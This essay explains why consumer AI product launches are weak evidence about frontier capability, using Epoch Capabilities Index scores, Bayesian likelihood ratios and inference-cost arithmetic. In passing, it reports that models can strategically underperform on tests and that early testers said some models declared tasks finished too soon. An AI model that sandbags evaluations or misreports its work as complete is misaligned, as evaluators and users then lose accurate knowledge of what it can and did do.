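# Consumer AI products as evidence about frontier AI capability

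## Models, products and the capability frontier

Most people encounter AI through consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Their developers tune these products for speed, price and mass use, and often have stronger models they have not released. When a new release disappoints, some observers conclude that AI progress as a whole has slowed, as many did after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Whether they are right to infer this depends on how closely the product tracks the capability frontier, which is the most that any existing AI model, released or not, can do at its best settings. A weak launch is a product release that improves on its predecessors by less than informed observers expected.

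### Training, inference and reasoning effort

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token. A token may be a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The function's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters.

Developers set a model's parameters during training. The model predicts enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter to improve the predictions. Later stages reward good answers and solved problems. Training is expensive, and the developer pays for it before the model has any customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-5 took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure it labels speculative. Inference means running the finished model,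 and the developer pays for it with every request.

During inference, a model produces its answer one token at a time. Each token takes a pass through the network and then becomes part of the input for the next pass. A single pass does a limited amount of computation, and a hard problem may need more steps than that allows. A model that first writes out intermediate steps can carry partial results forward, check them, drop a bad approach and try another. Models trained to do this at length are called reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) notes that extra computation at inference can lift a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest.

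A setting called reasoning effort limits how much of this preliminary work a model may do. In OpenAI's API, the interface through which software developers buy direct access to its models, GPT-6.1 Terra has six levels: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Medium is the default. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, advises starting there and going higher only where the gain in quality justifies the added time and tokens.

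OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A 500-token answer therefore costs two cents to write. If the model first generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning, which OpenAI bills as output, the same answer costs 82 cents and takes much longer to arrive. This comparison only works within one model, because a better model can get better results in less time. In OpenAI's simulations of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

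### Four things called "the latest AI"

"The latest AI" may mean any of four things, and OpenAI's line-up in late November 2026 shows how much they differ.

People who use ChatGPT without paying get quick replies from GPT-5.6 Luna by default, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Luna is the fastest and cheapest member of a family that dates from July, and paying users have since moved on to GPT-6. Free users therefore get a small model from the previous generation. Usage limits, safeguards and the interface also affect what people experience. For instance, when subscribers on the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at medium effort.

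The same model can do more at full effort. Free users can press a Think button that gives Luna longer to work, and developers can raise its effort through the API. Product names do not always distinguish between versions. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI introduced a version of Sol tuned for everyday chats and kept a different Sol for its work and coding tools. Launch-day benchmark scores reflect full effort. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the published scores are the maximum at any effort and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its prompts and tools differ. Researchers also have to watch for these differences, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers misrepresent AI capability, includes a check on whether papers disclose the reasoning mode they tested.

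The released frontier is the most that any publicly available model can do at its best settings. OpenAI's candidate is GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects. Even subscribers can miss it, because the top setting in the ordinary chat window still runs GPT-6 Astra, the September model. GPT-6.2 Astra is available to them in ChatGPT Work and in the coding tool Codex.

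The internal frontier is the most that any model inside a developer can do, including unreleased ones. Outsiders can seldom observe it directly, but they learn something about it when a flagship model comes out. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Astra was therefore in use while ChatGPT's paying users still had GPT-5.6 Sol and its free users had Luna. It is harder to determine how long such a lead usually lasts.

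Models from a single developer nearly always rank in the same order. A model at its default setting performs worse than it does at full effort, a cheap model at full effort performs worse than the best released model, and the best internal model is at least as good as the best released one. This order may not hold across developers, because one company's product may outperform every model another company has internally. A product launch is therefore direct evidence about its own developer's capability and only indirect evidence about the field's.

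News about a lab's internal use of AI can also mislead, because an internally deployed model may already be on sale. Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models by the work they do inside a lab: AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models and looking after core infrastructure. Earlier papers reserved the term for systems available only to the developer, but Charnock and colleagues dropped that condition because it would exclude models that do safety-critical work inside a company and are also on sale. OpenAI's Codex fits their definition because OpenAI's researchers used it to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. Anthropic's Mythos model was both internally deployed and unreleased for a while, and staff used it widely in the later stages of its development. A half-trained model that nobody uses yet is unreleased but not deployed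 anywhere. So when a report says that a lab's engineers rely on AI all day, they may be using the same products that customers can buy.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring these distances requires a common scale. A single benchmark, the standard kind of test for AI models, is a poor one because it can't separate models that all score near 100% or all fail. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Its method comes from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind funded the paper. The method uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

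Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same improvement should take it from 25% to 72%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark results, not release dates or computing power. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

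The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across all effort settings. An ECI score therefore describes a model at full effort. The index doesn't measure default settings unless the developer sells the quick option as a separate model. OpenAI did that with GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. ChatGPT's menu offered GPT-5.5 Instant for everyday questions, a Thinking version for complex tasks and, on the more expensive plans, a Pro version for what OpenAI called research-grade work. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for that family and the next one, with the month in which the trend line for frontier models crossed each score.

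| OpenAI model | Released | ECI | Frontier trend crossed this score in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 143.6 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 156.2 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 158.9 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | May 2026 |

GPT-5.5 Instant scores 15 points below GPT-5.5. Anyone who judged AI by Instant in May 2026 was seeing roughly the frontier of 15 months earlier. In August, OpenAI made Luna the default for free users. Luna at full effort scores more than 12 points above Instant, so the free product may have improved a great deal that week, but the frontier did not move, because Luna had been on sale since July.

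The trend line runs through the models that set records from September 2024 onwards and rises by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. A year of progress at the newer rate would raise a model's score from about 19% to 81% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, if the benchmark's difficulty were midway between the model's starting and ending scores on the index. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch puts this lag at four months, but the 14-point trend would imply nearly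 seven, so conversions from points to months are rough.

The most recent records are above the trend line. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The trend value for mid-November is 168, and the 90% prediction interval extends up to about 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the very top of the expected range. Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, is about 18 points below the released frontier even at full effort, which is about fifteen months of progress at the trend rate.

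*General capability*, a forum essay, objects that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of scores on Epoch AI's scale, much as the step from IQ 115 to 130 need not represent the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Epoch AI itself warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field. The spacing objection mainly weakens claims about how fast capability is improving, because a different scale could make the curve steeper or flatter. It has less effect on claims about which models are more capable, since no respacing would put GPT-5.5 Instant above GPT-5.5 or level with the record scores of 2026.

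### Level and rate

The level of the frontier is where it stands on a given day, and the rate is how fast it rises. Estimating the rate requires many months of releases. Epoch AI analyzed about four years of scores and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the later two years as in the earlier two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. A single launch adds one point to such a series, and only if the new model is at the frontier.

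Estimating the rate of AI progress from two product launches can be misleading. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, and it scores 149.6, no better than GPT-5, which came out three months earlier. Someone comparing only those two launches would have concluded that progress had stopped. Five days later, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.1. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, and its score of 155.1 is almost exactly on the trend line.

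GPT-6.2, launched in November 2026, drew complaints from early testers but scored well on benchmarks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that testers complained of unproductive loops, tasks that the models declared finished too soon and confusing replies. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, which would mean they had tried a build that customers never received. By OpenAI's own figures, which Rojas relays, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and it roughly equals the record on the ECI. The complaints and the scores may both be accurate. Before drawing conclusions about AI progress from such complaints, one needs to know whether the disappointed users saw the product at its defaults, the model at full effort, the released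 frontier or the internal frontier.

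## How far a weak launch should move a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress has stalled, and then a much-anticipated product disappoints. How far they should raise that estimate depends on how often launches disappoint when progress is fine. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the new estimate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

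The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. An observation changes the odds by multiplication:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. For a weak launch, it is

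P(weak | stalled) / P(weak | on trend)

where P(weak | stalled) means the probability of a weak launch if progress has stalled. "Stalled" means here that the capability frontier has more or less stopped rising, and "on trend" means that it is still rising at its recent rate. If weak launches are equally common in both cases, the ratio is 1 and a weak launch should change nobody's mind.

Alan Turing used this ratio for codebreaking in the Second World War. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing worked with its logarithm, which let him add independent pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. Turing's unit was the deciban, a tenth of a "ban", which he named after Banbury, the town where the score sheets were printed. A ratio of 10 is ten decibans, and a ratio of 2 is about three. One deciban is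 a ratio of about 5/4, and Good thought human intuition could barely detect anything smaller.

Good's *Weight of Evidence* also explains why percentage points are a poor measure of how strong evidence is. A rise of 25 points takes someone from 50% to 75%, or from 75% to certainty, but it would take someone who started at 90% to an impossible 115%. Multiplying the odds by a ratio avoids this problem. With a ratio of 1.5, a person who starts at 20% ends at 27%, and a person who starts at 50% ends at 60%. Both have learned the same thing from the launch, and they still disagree because they started with different beliefs.

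### The argument and a worked example

The argument that weak launches are weak evidence has three premises:

1. Developers build consumer products to a cost.
2. A product built to a cost will fairly often disappoint, even when the frontier is on trend.
3. Evidence is only as strong as its likelihood ratio.

It follows that a weak launch of a consumer product is weak evidence that progress has stalled.

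Suppose a company releases its best model at full strength, whatever it costs to run. To use invented numbers, say the probability of a weak launch is 0.9 if progress has stalled and 0.2 if progress is on trend. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in favor of a stall. Someone who gave a stall a 20% chance before the launch (odds of 1 to 4) should raise that to 53% (odds of 4.5 to 4) if the launch is weak.

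The company might instead build the product to be cheap and fast for hundreds of millions of people. The chance of a weak launch if progress has stalled is still about 0.9. It stays below 1 because a company with a stalled frontier could still impress people by releasing a better model that it had been holding back. But if progress is on trend, the chance of a weak launch is much higher than before, say 0.6, because the company has put some of its gains into lower prices and faster answers. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the 20% belief that progress has stalled rises to only 27%. In Turing's units, the weak flagship provides 6.5 decibans of evidence and the weak product 1.8, which is not far above the smallest amount Good thought people could notice.

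The 0.6 needs more justification than the 0.9. Even raising the 0.9 to 1, the highest possible probability, would increase the ratio for the cheap product only to 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the belief only to 29%. The table shows what happens when the 0.6 changes and everything else stays the same. Its last column gives the belief in a stall after a strong launch, meaning any launch that isn't weak.

| Chance of a weak launch if progress is on trend | Likelihood ratio of a weak launch | Belief in a stall after a weak launch | Belief in a stall after a strong launch |
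|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (full-strength flagship) | 4.5 | 53% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 2.25 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.6 (cost-optimised product) | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% | 11% |

The example has only two hypotheses, but progress could also slow without stopping. If the chance of a weak launch were 0.75 under slower progress, the likelihood ratio between "slowed" and "on trend" would be 0.75/0.6 = 1.25, or about one deciban. A single launch is therefore very weak evidence for telling a mild slowdown from normal progress, although many people cite launches for this purpose.

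### Where critics can attack it

Developers don't build every consumer product to a cost. A company may release its best model at a high price, with as much thinking time as the task requires, and then the flagship numbers apply. Many launches combine a version like this with a more limited free default. In those cases, only someone who tested the most expensive version at full effort and found it disappointing has seen something close to a weak flagship.

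Another objection is that companies do economise, but perhaps because their expensive models have stopped improving, in which case the cheap product would itself be a symptom of stalled progress. This objection applies to the step from the first premise to the second, which assumes that companies would economise just as much if their models were still improving.

A launch is weak only relative to what informed observers expected, which complicates the premise that cheap products fairly often disappoint. Observers who know that companies design products to meet a cost limit should already have lowered their expectations, so these products should disappoint them less often. Suppose they adjust so well that launches fall short of their expectations exactly half the time. If there is a 20% chance of a stall, and a 90% chance of a weak launch given a stall, then the chance of a weak launch when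 progress is on trend must be 40%, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. A weak launch would then raise the belief in a stall from 20% to 36%.

This objection is good, so the 0.6 applies only where expectations are too high. They may be too high because a company promoted the launch heavily, or because observers extrapolate from benchmark records that models set at full effort, then try the product at its default settings. Where observers have carefully forecast the product itself, a launch that falls short should count for more.

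Critics can also object that all these probabilities are guesses. I. J. Good considered ranges of probability more fundamental than exact values, and a range is enough here. Someone who can only place the chance of a weak launch under normal progress between 0.4 and 0.8 should end up with a probability between 22% and 36% that progress has stalled. That range is vague, but it rules out both ignoring the launch and concluding that progress has probably stalled.

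In the philosophy of science, Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* challenges the premise about likelihood ratios. It criticises the view that absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence when researchers had strong reason to expect to find something. Scientists who study the deep past seldom have such strong expectations, but they still appeal to missing evidence. Brewer thinks they are right to, because the appeal gives them a framework for investigating other hypotheses connected with the main one. On this view, a weak launch would mainly be a reason to ask whether the company had switched to a smaller model or run short of chips.

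That is sensible advice, and Bayes' rule supports it. If an observer learns that the company spared no expense, the chance of a weak launch without a stall drops from 0.6 to 0.2, and the belief in a stall rises from 27% to 53%. Finding out why a launch was weak can move a belief further than the launch did. But Brewer's criticism doesn't affect the arithmetic, because Bayes' rule has no threshold below which missing evidence stops counting. A small difference between the two probabilities produces a small update.

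### Conservation of expected evidence

A weak launch should still move a belief slightly. People who expect fast progress sometimes respond to every disappointing product by saying that the company has something better it hasn't released. This is often true. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-6 Astra on open mathematical problems before releasing it. But this can't excuse every disappointment. As Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, if a strong launch would raise confidence in fast progress, a weak launch must lower it.

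Before an observation, a person can list the beliefs they would hold after each possible outcome. Yudkowsky's essay gives the name "conservation of expected evidence" to the rule that the average of those later beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the present belief. It follows directly from the definition of conditional probability. For a hypothesis H and an observation E that may or may not occur,

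P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

In the example of the cheap product, the overall chance of a weak launch is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, and the chance of a strong one is 0.34. A strong launch has a probability of 0.1 if progress has stalled and 0.4 if it is on trend. The ratio is 1/4, which lowers the 20% belief in a stall to 6%. The two outcomes average out as they should:

0.66 × 27% + 0.34 × 6% = 20%

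A weak launch raises the belief by 7 points, while a strong launch, which is about half as likely, lowers it by 14. Yudkowsky makes the general point that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

An optimist might drop to 6% after a strong launch but stay at 20% after a weak one, reasoning that the company must be hiding a better model. The optimist's later beliefs would then average 0.66 × 20% + 0.34 × 6%, or about 15%. Since the optimist can predict before the launch that their estimate will fall on average, they should already have lowered it. A pessimist can make the opposite mistake by moving to 27% after a weak launch but staying at 20% after a strong one, dismissing it as benchmark gaming. The pessimist's later beliefs would average about 25%.

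The optimist can consistently ignore weak launches only by holding that products are no evidence about the frontier. The chance of a weak launch would then be 0.9 whether or not progress had stalled, and the chance of a strong one would be 0.1 either way, so the optimist would have to ignore strong launches too. Anyone who would take a strong launch as good news about AI progress has to take a weak one as at least slightly bad news.

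Yudkowsky's example of the error comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court treated a bad life as proof of guilt, but it treated a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison counted against the accused. Someone who saw only one trial would hear only half of each argument, which might have sounded reasonable. Yudkowsky notes that this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance. An observer of AI can do the same by deciding before a launch what would count as weak and how far each result would change their belief.

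Some companies hold back their best models, which is one reason to put the chance of a weak launch, assuming normal progress, at 0.6 instead of 0.2. Anyone who chose 0.6 for that reason has already accounted for unreleased models, and citing them again after the launch would count them twice.

Good describes a related check that Turing found: the expected likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is always 1. If progress is really on trend, a launch of the cheap product multiplies the odds of a stall by 1.5 with probability 0.6, and by 0.25 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Any other average means there is a mistake in the numbers.

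Turing also calculated how many decibans a codebreaking procedure could be expected to yield before anyone ran it, which made it possible to judge whether the procedure was worthwhile. We can do the same for launches. If progress is on trend, launching a full-strength flagship yields an average of 5.9 decibans in favour of that conclusion, while launching a cheap product yields 1.4. If progress has stalled, the two launches yield averages of 5.0 and 1.0 decibans in favour of a stall. With these numbers, a flagship launch provides roughly four to five times as much evidence about whether AI has stalled as a cheap product launch.

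### Why success shows more than failure

In the example, a strong launch of the cheap product changes the odds by a factor of 4 and a weak one by a factor of only 1.5. This imbalance is common. Good describes a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six doubles the odds that the die is loaded. Any other number lowers them by only a fifth, because most rolls of a loaded die aren't sixes either.

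The difference between success and failure as evidence is much larger for individual tasks. If an AI model solves a hard problem that nobody had solved before, and critics can rule out human help and an answer already available somewhere, there is little doubt that some AI can solve it. A failure has many more possible explanations. The app may have sent the request to a small model, or the model may have had too little time to think. The user may have phrased the question badly, or a safeguard may have blocked the answer.

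Philosophers distinguish having a capability (competence) from displaying it (performance). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a definition by Harding and Sharadin under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A competent system can therefore perform poorly. In 2020, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 did worse than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Better prompts later took the same model above 70%, so the early results had shown only that one way of prompting it didn't work.

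Developers can make this mistake about their own models. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for cyberattacks, argues that a developer's evaluation is a lower bound on a model's capability, because outsiders with better tools or more computing power may get more out of the model than the developer did with its own prompts, software tools and budget. Models can also underperform strategically on tests. A customer who has used the default settings for an afternoon has much less reason than the developer's evaluators to be sure of having found the model's limit.

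Small handicaps can also add up. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with nine test settings, such as which tools are available and whether the model may reason at length. If each setting preserves 95% of what the model could do, and the losses multiply, the model shows 63% of its capability. If each preserves 90%, it shows 39%. The paper acknowledges that in practice the settings interact and can make up for one another, so these figures are only indicative.

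The same audit estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts it examined state conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the particular models tested. The median paper had tested models 10.45 points below the best public model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate. That figure may be an overestimate, because most papers don't say when they ran their tests and the auditors had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. The auditors didn't repeat the tests with better models, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures would have become successes.

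A failure can still be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. In a companion essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains that a missing observation is stronger evidence against a cause the more likely that cause was to produce it. Gaps in the fossil record are weak evidence against a species because animals rarely become fossils, but they would be strong evidence if fossils formed easily. Similarly, if skilled testers give the best available model plenty of time, good tools and hundreds of attempts, and it still can't do something, it probably lacks the capability, because a capable model would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

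Success has limits as evidence too. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can produce the solution, but it lacks the capability on Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires reliable success. An excellent result in mathematics is also little evidence that the model can book a flight. A strong launch is weaker evidence of progress than a solved problem is of capability, because a company whose research had stalled could still impress the public with a model it had finished a year earlier.

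### Repeated launches

Weak evidence accumulates. If three cheap products disappoint, and each launch is independent of the others, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.4. This raises a 20% belief in a stall to 46%, almost as far as one weak flagship would. An observer who dismisses each launch separately and starts again from 20% each time will miss this combined effect.

Weak launches are independent evidence only if, once we know whether progress is on trend or has stalled, one weak launch doesn't make the next more likely. Launches often don't meet this condition. For example, a chip shortage could make many launches weak at once by forcing every company to sell smaller models for a year.

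Suppose there is a 60% chance of a chip shortage, whether or not progress has stalled. If progress is on trend, a product launch has a 0.9 chance of being weak during a shortage and a 0.15 chance otherwise, so the overall chance is 0.6, as before (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15). If progress has stalled, the chance is 0.9 with or without a shortage.

The first weak launch raises the belief in a stall from 20% to 27%, as before. But if progress is on trend, it also raises the chance of a shortage from 60% to 90%. Observers should then expect the next launch to be weak too, so a second weak launch has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. The belief rises to 29.0% after two weak launches and 29.3% after three. Three independent weak launches would have raised it to 46%.

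Finding out about the chips is more useful here than waiting for another launch. If observers learn that there is a shortage, the weak launches are not evidence about progress, and their belief in a stall should return to 20%. If they learn that there is no shortage, even one weak launch has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.15 = 6, which should raise that belief from 20% to 60%. A possible shared cause makes repeated launches less informative only until it is ruled out.

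Weak launches from several companies with different chip suppliers and business models would probably count for more than several from one company, though there are exceptions. Philosophers call this idea the variety-of-evidence thesis. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) describes a plausible version of it, in which positive results from several independent instruments support a hypothesis more than those from a single instrument. Claveau and Grenier show that the thesis fails in more circumstances than earlier work had suggested, and they call it at best "an exception-prone rule of thumb". Repeated agreement can complicate the comparison by raising confidence in the instrument itself. If one company's products had tracked the frontier closely for years, three weak launches from that company could be more worrying than one each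 from three companies whose products had always lagged.

Strong launches count as evidence too. In the example, two weak launches and one strong one, all independent, have a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.56, which lowers the belief in a stall from 20% to 12%. It takes four weak launches to outweigh one strong one. Someone who remembers only the weak launches will therefore greatly overestimate the chance of a stall, even if they judge each of those launches correctly.

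Reviews of the same launch are even less independent than launches during a chip shortage. Ten journalists who try the same product in the same week have mostly observed one thing ten times. Their reviews help to establish that the launch was weak, but after that, more reviews add almost no evidence about the frontier. A reader who treated ten bad reviews as ten independent launches would raise a 20% belief to 94%. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found in experiments that many people fail to correct for double-counting when their sources overlap, so their beliefs respond too strongly to repeated information.

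### How people misjudge weak evidence

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler argue that people usually know whether a piece of news is good or bad but are less certain how much it should count. As a result, people treat most news as moderately strong, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

In one experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 500 participants saw a card from one of two decks and estimated which deck it came from. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, and the researchers varied how lopsided the decks were. Almost everyone adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but they overreacted when the correct likelihood ratio was below 1.5 and underreacted when it was 2 or more. They treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. The researchers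 found the same pattern among 500 basketball fans who predicted game outcomes, and in data from betting and financial markets.

The weak product launch in the example has a ratio of 1.5, which is at the point where the overreaction fades out. The bias would matter more if the chance of a weak launch under normal progress were 0.8, which would make the ratio 1.1. Even then, a person who gave the launch twice its proper weight on Turing's logarithmic scale would make only a trivial error, ending up at 24% instead of 22%. Mistaking a cheap product for a full-strength flagship is far more serious, because it would move the same person to 53%.

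That mistake is easy to make because people can't see the better model. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports experiments in which participants drew conclusions from information selected for them. Some corrected fully for the selection, but many others ignored what they couldn't see and stated exactly the beliefs one would expect if the visible information were complete. People who judge AI by its products are in a similar position, since companies choose which models to release. But companies also keep quiet about failed training runs, so the hidden information may include bad news about progress as well as better models.

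## Serving costs and compute rationing

In the worked example, a cost-limited product had a 60% chance of disappointing even while progress was on trend. That figure is plausible only if saving money makes a product noticeably less capable. How much capability it loses depends on what the provider spends to produce an answer and which parts of that spending it can cut.

### What one answer costs

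Providers run language models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. To produce a token, a GPU reads the model's parameters from its memory and does about two arithmetic operations with each one. The reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. But a GPU can use each parameter it reads for many customers' requests at the same time, so providers process requests in batches.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts with a simple formula. Let N be the number of parameters, p the bytes each one takes up, B the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the GPU can read per second), C the number of operations it can do per second, and b the batch size. Then

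time per token = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

GPU time spent on each token = time per token / b

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, which normally take up two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 GPU can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so reading the whole model takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one request takes only 0.016 milliseconds, and the GPU's arithmetic units sit idle the rest of the time. By this calculation, the GPU could serve about 300 requests at once without slowing down. At Erdil's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost $2.69 with one request at a time and just under one cent with 300. Beyond that, everyone's tokens arrive more slowly and the cost per token stops falling.

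Real costs are higher because providers have to spread a large model over many GPUs, which then spend time exchanging results, and because the GPUs have to reread each customer's conversation for every new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses a more realistic example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. These active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic a token needs. But a rack of 72 GPUs still has to read nearly all of the trillion parameters, because different customers' tokens use different ones.

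Suppose a customer sends 8,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and gets 1,000 back. The rack processes the 8,000 input tokens in parallel, which takes about one millisecond of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, reading 500 gigabytes of parameters for each token. The 1,000 reads take 868 milliseconds in total, whether the rack is serving one customer or hundreds. Rereading each customer's text adds about half a millisecond per answer. Writing an answer for a single customer would therefore occupy the rack for about 870 milliseconds. Writing answers for 870 customers together takes about 1,300 milliseconds, or 1.5 milliseconds per answer.

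Epoch AI then adjusted the calculation to fit 111 test runs on real hardware, which lowered the estimate for a rack to about 400,000 tokens a second, or 400 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Reasoning takes much more compute, because a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before the same answer goes through the slow token-by-token stage 21,000 times instead of 1,000, with more earlier text to process each time.

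### Speed and waiting

A provider can speed up answers by splitting a model over more GPUs and serving fewer customers at once. This gets expensive quickly, because the GPUs have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and adding GPUs doesn't shorten those exchanges. Erdil estimates that a sensible compromise for Llama 3.1-405B would serve 58 customers at 61 tokens a second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. The model's top speed is 122 tokens a second, with 48 GPUs working for one customer. At Erdil's rental price this costs about $219 per million tokens, so doubling the speed multiplies the cost by more than 160. A provider that stopped a little short of the top speed could share the GPUs among several customers and pay much less.

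A bigger batch makes answers slower but no worse, so this trade-off hides capability only indirectly, because customers dislike waiting. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed users accept. At that speed, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take nine and a half minutes. Even a company with unlimited free chips wouldn't make every ChatGPT user wait that long for simple requests such as recipes.

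Larger models are also slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that if a model uses all its parameters for every token, its speed falls with the square root of its size. A model ten times as large would therefore run at about a third of the speed.

A product that suddenly gets faster hasn't necessarily become weaker, because some ways of speeding up a model don't affect the quality of its output. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model gives a predicted token at least as high a probability as the small model did, the system keeps it. If the large model gives it half the probability, the system keeps it half the time. When the system rejects a token, it draws a replacement in a way that exactly corrects for the small model's influence, so the text has the same statistical distribution as if the large model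 had written all of it. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1-405B at about the same cost per token.

### What a provider can turn down

Other savings, such as serving a smaller model, do reduce what a product can do. Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1-405B costs about five times as much per token as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and runs at little more than half the speed. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the cheaper Luna scores 4.9 points below Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index at full effort. Someone who judges OpenAI by Luna will therefore place the company about four months too far back, even before accounting for any difference in settings.

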